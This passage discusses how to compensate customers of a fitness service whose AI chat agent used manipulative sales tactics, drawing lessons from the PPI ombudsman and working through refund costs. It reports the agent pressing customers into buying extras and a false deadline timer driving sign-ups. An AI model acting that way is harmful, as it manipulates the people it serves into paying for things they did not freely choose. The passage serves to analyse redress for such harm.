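The PPI ombudsman often had to work out what had happened in a sale from people's memories, old paperwork and staff training material. A chat agent can leave a word-for-word record of every conversation. At five minutes each, people would need 1,250 hours to read the 15,000 cancellation chats the fitness service had in three months. A separate AI model could sort them in far less time, with a person checking a sample and every unclear case. The FCA found that even a small sorting error can delay payments, so the service should resolve any remaining doubts in the customer's favour.

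Transcripts are less helpful if the agent treated every customer differently. Thomas concluded that the ombudsman couldn't safely decide PPI complaints in large groups, even though many firms had used standard scripts. An agent may have no standard script. The ombudsman could still identify tactic B's victims from payment records, but with tactic D it would have to work out which customers wanted their extras and which ones the agent had pressed into buying them. It could simplify the task by refunding every extra that a customer had initially refused or never opened.

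If Tactic C's timer raised monthly sign-ups from 5,000 to 5,500, a comparison with visitors who didn't see it could show that about 500 people joined because of the false deadline, but not which ones. Refunding the first month to all 5,500 would cost $264,000, eleven times the $24,000 those 500 paid. Splitting the $24,000 among all 5,500 would give each person $4.36, far less than the $48 each misled customer paid. The service could instead tell all 5,500 that the deadline was false and refund the first month to anyone who clicks a link. That would cost less than refunding everyone, but as with PPI, some of the people it owes would never claim.
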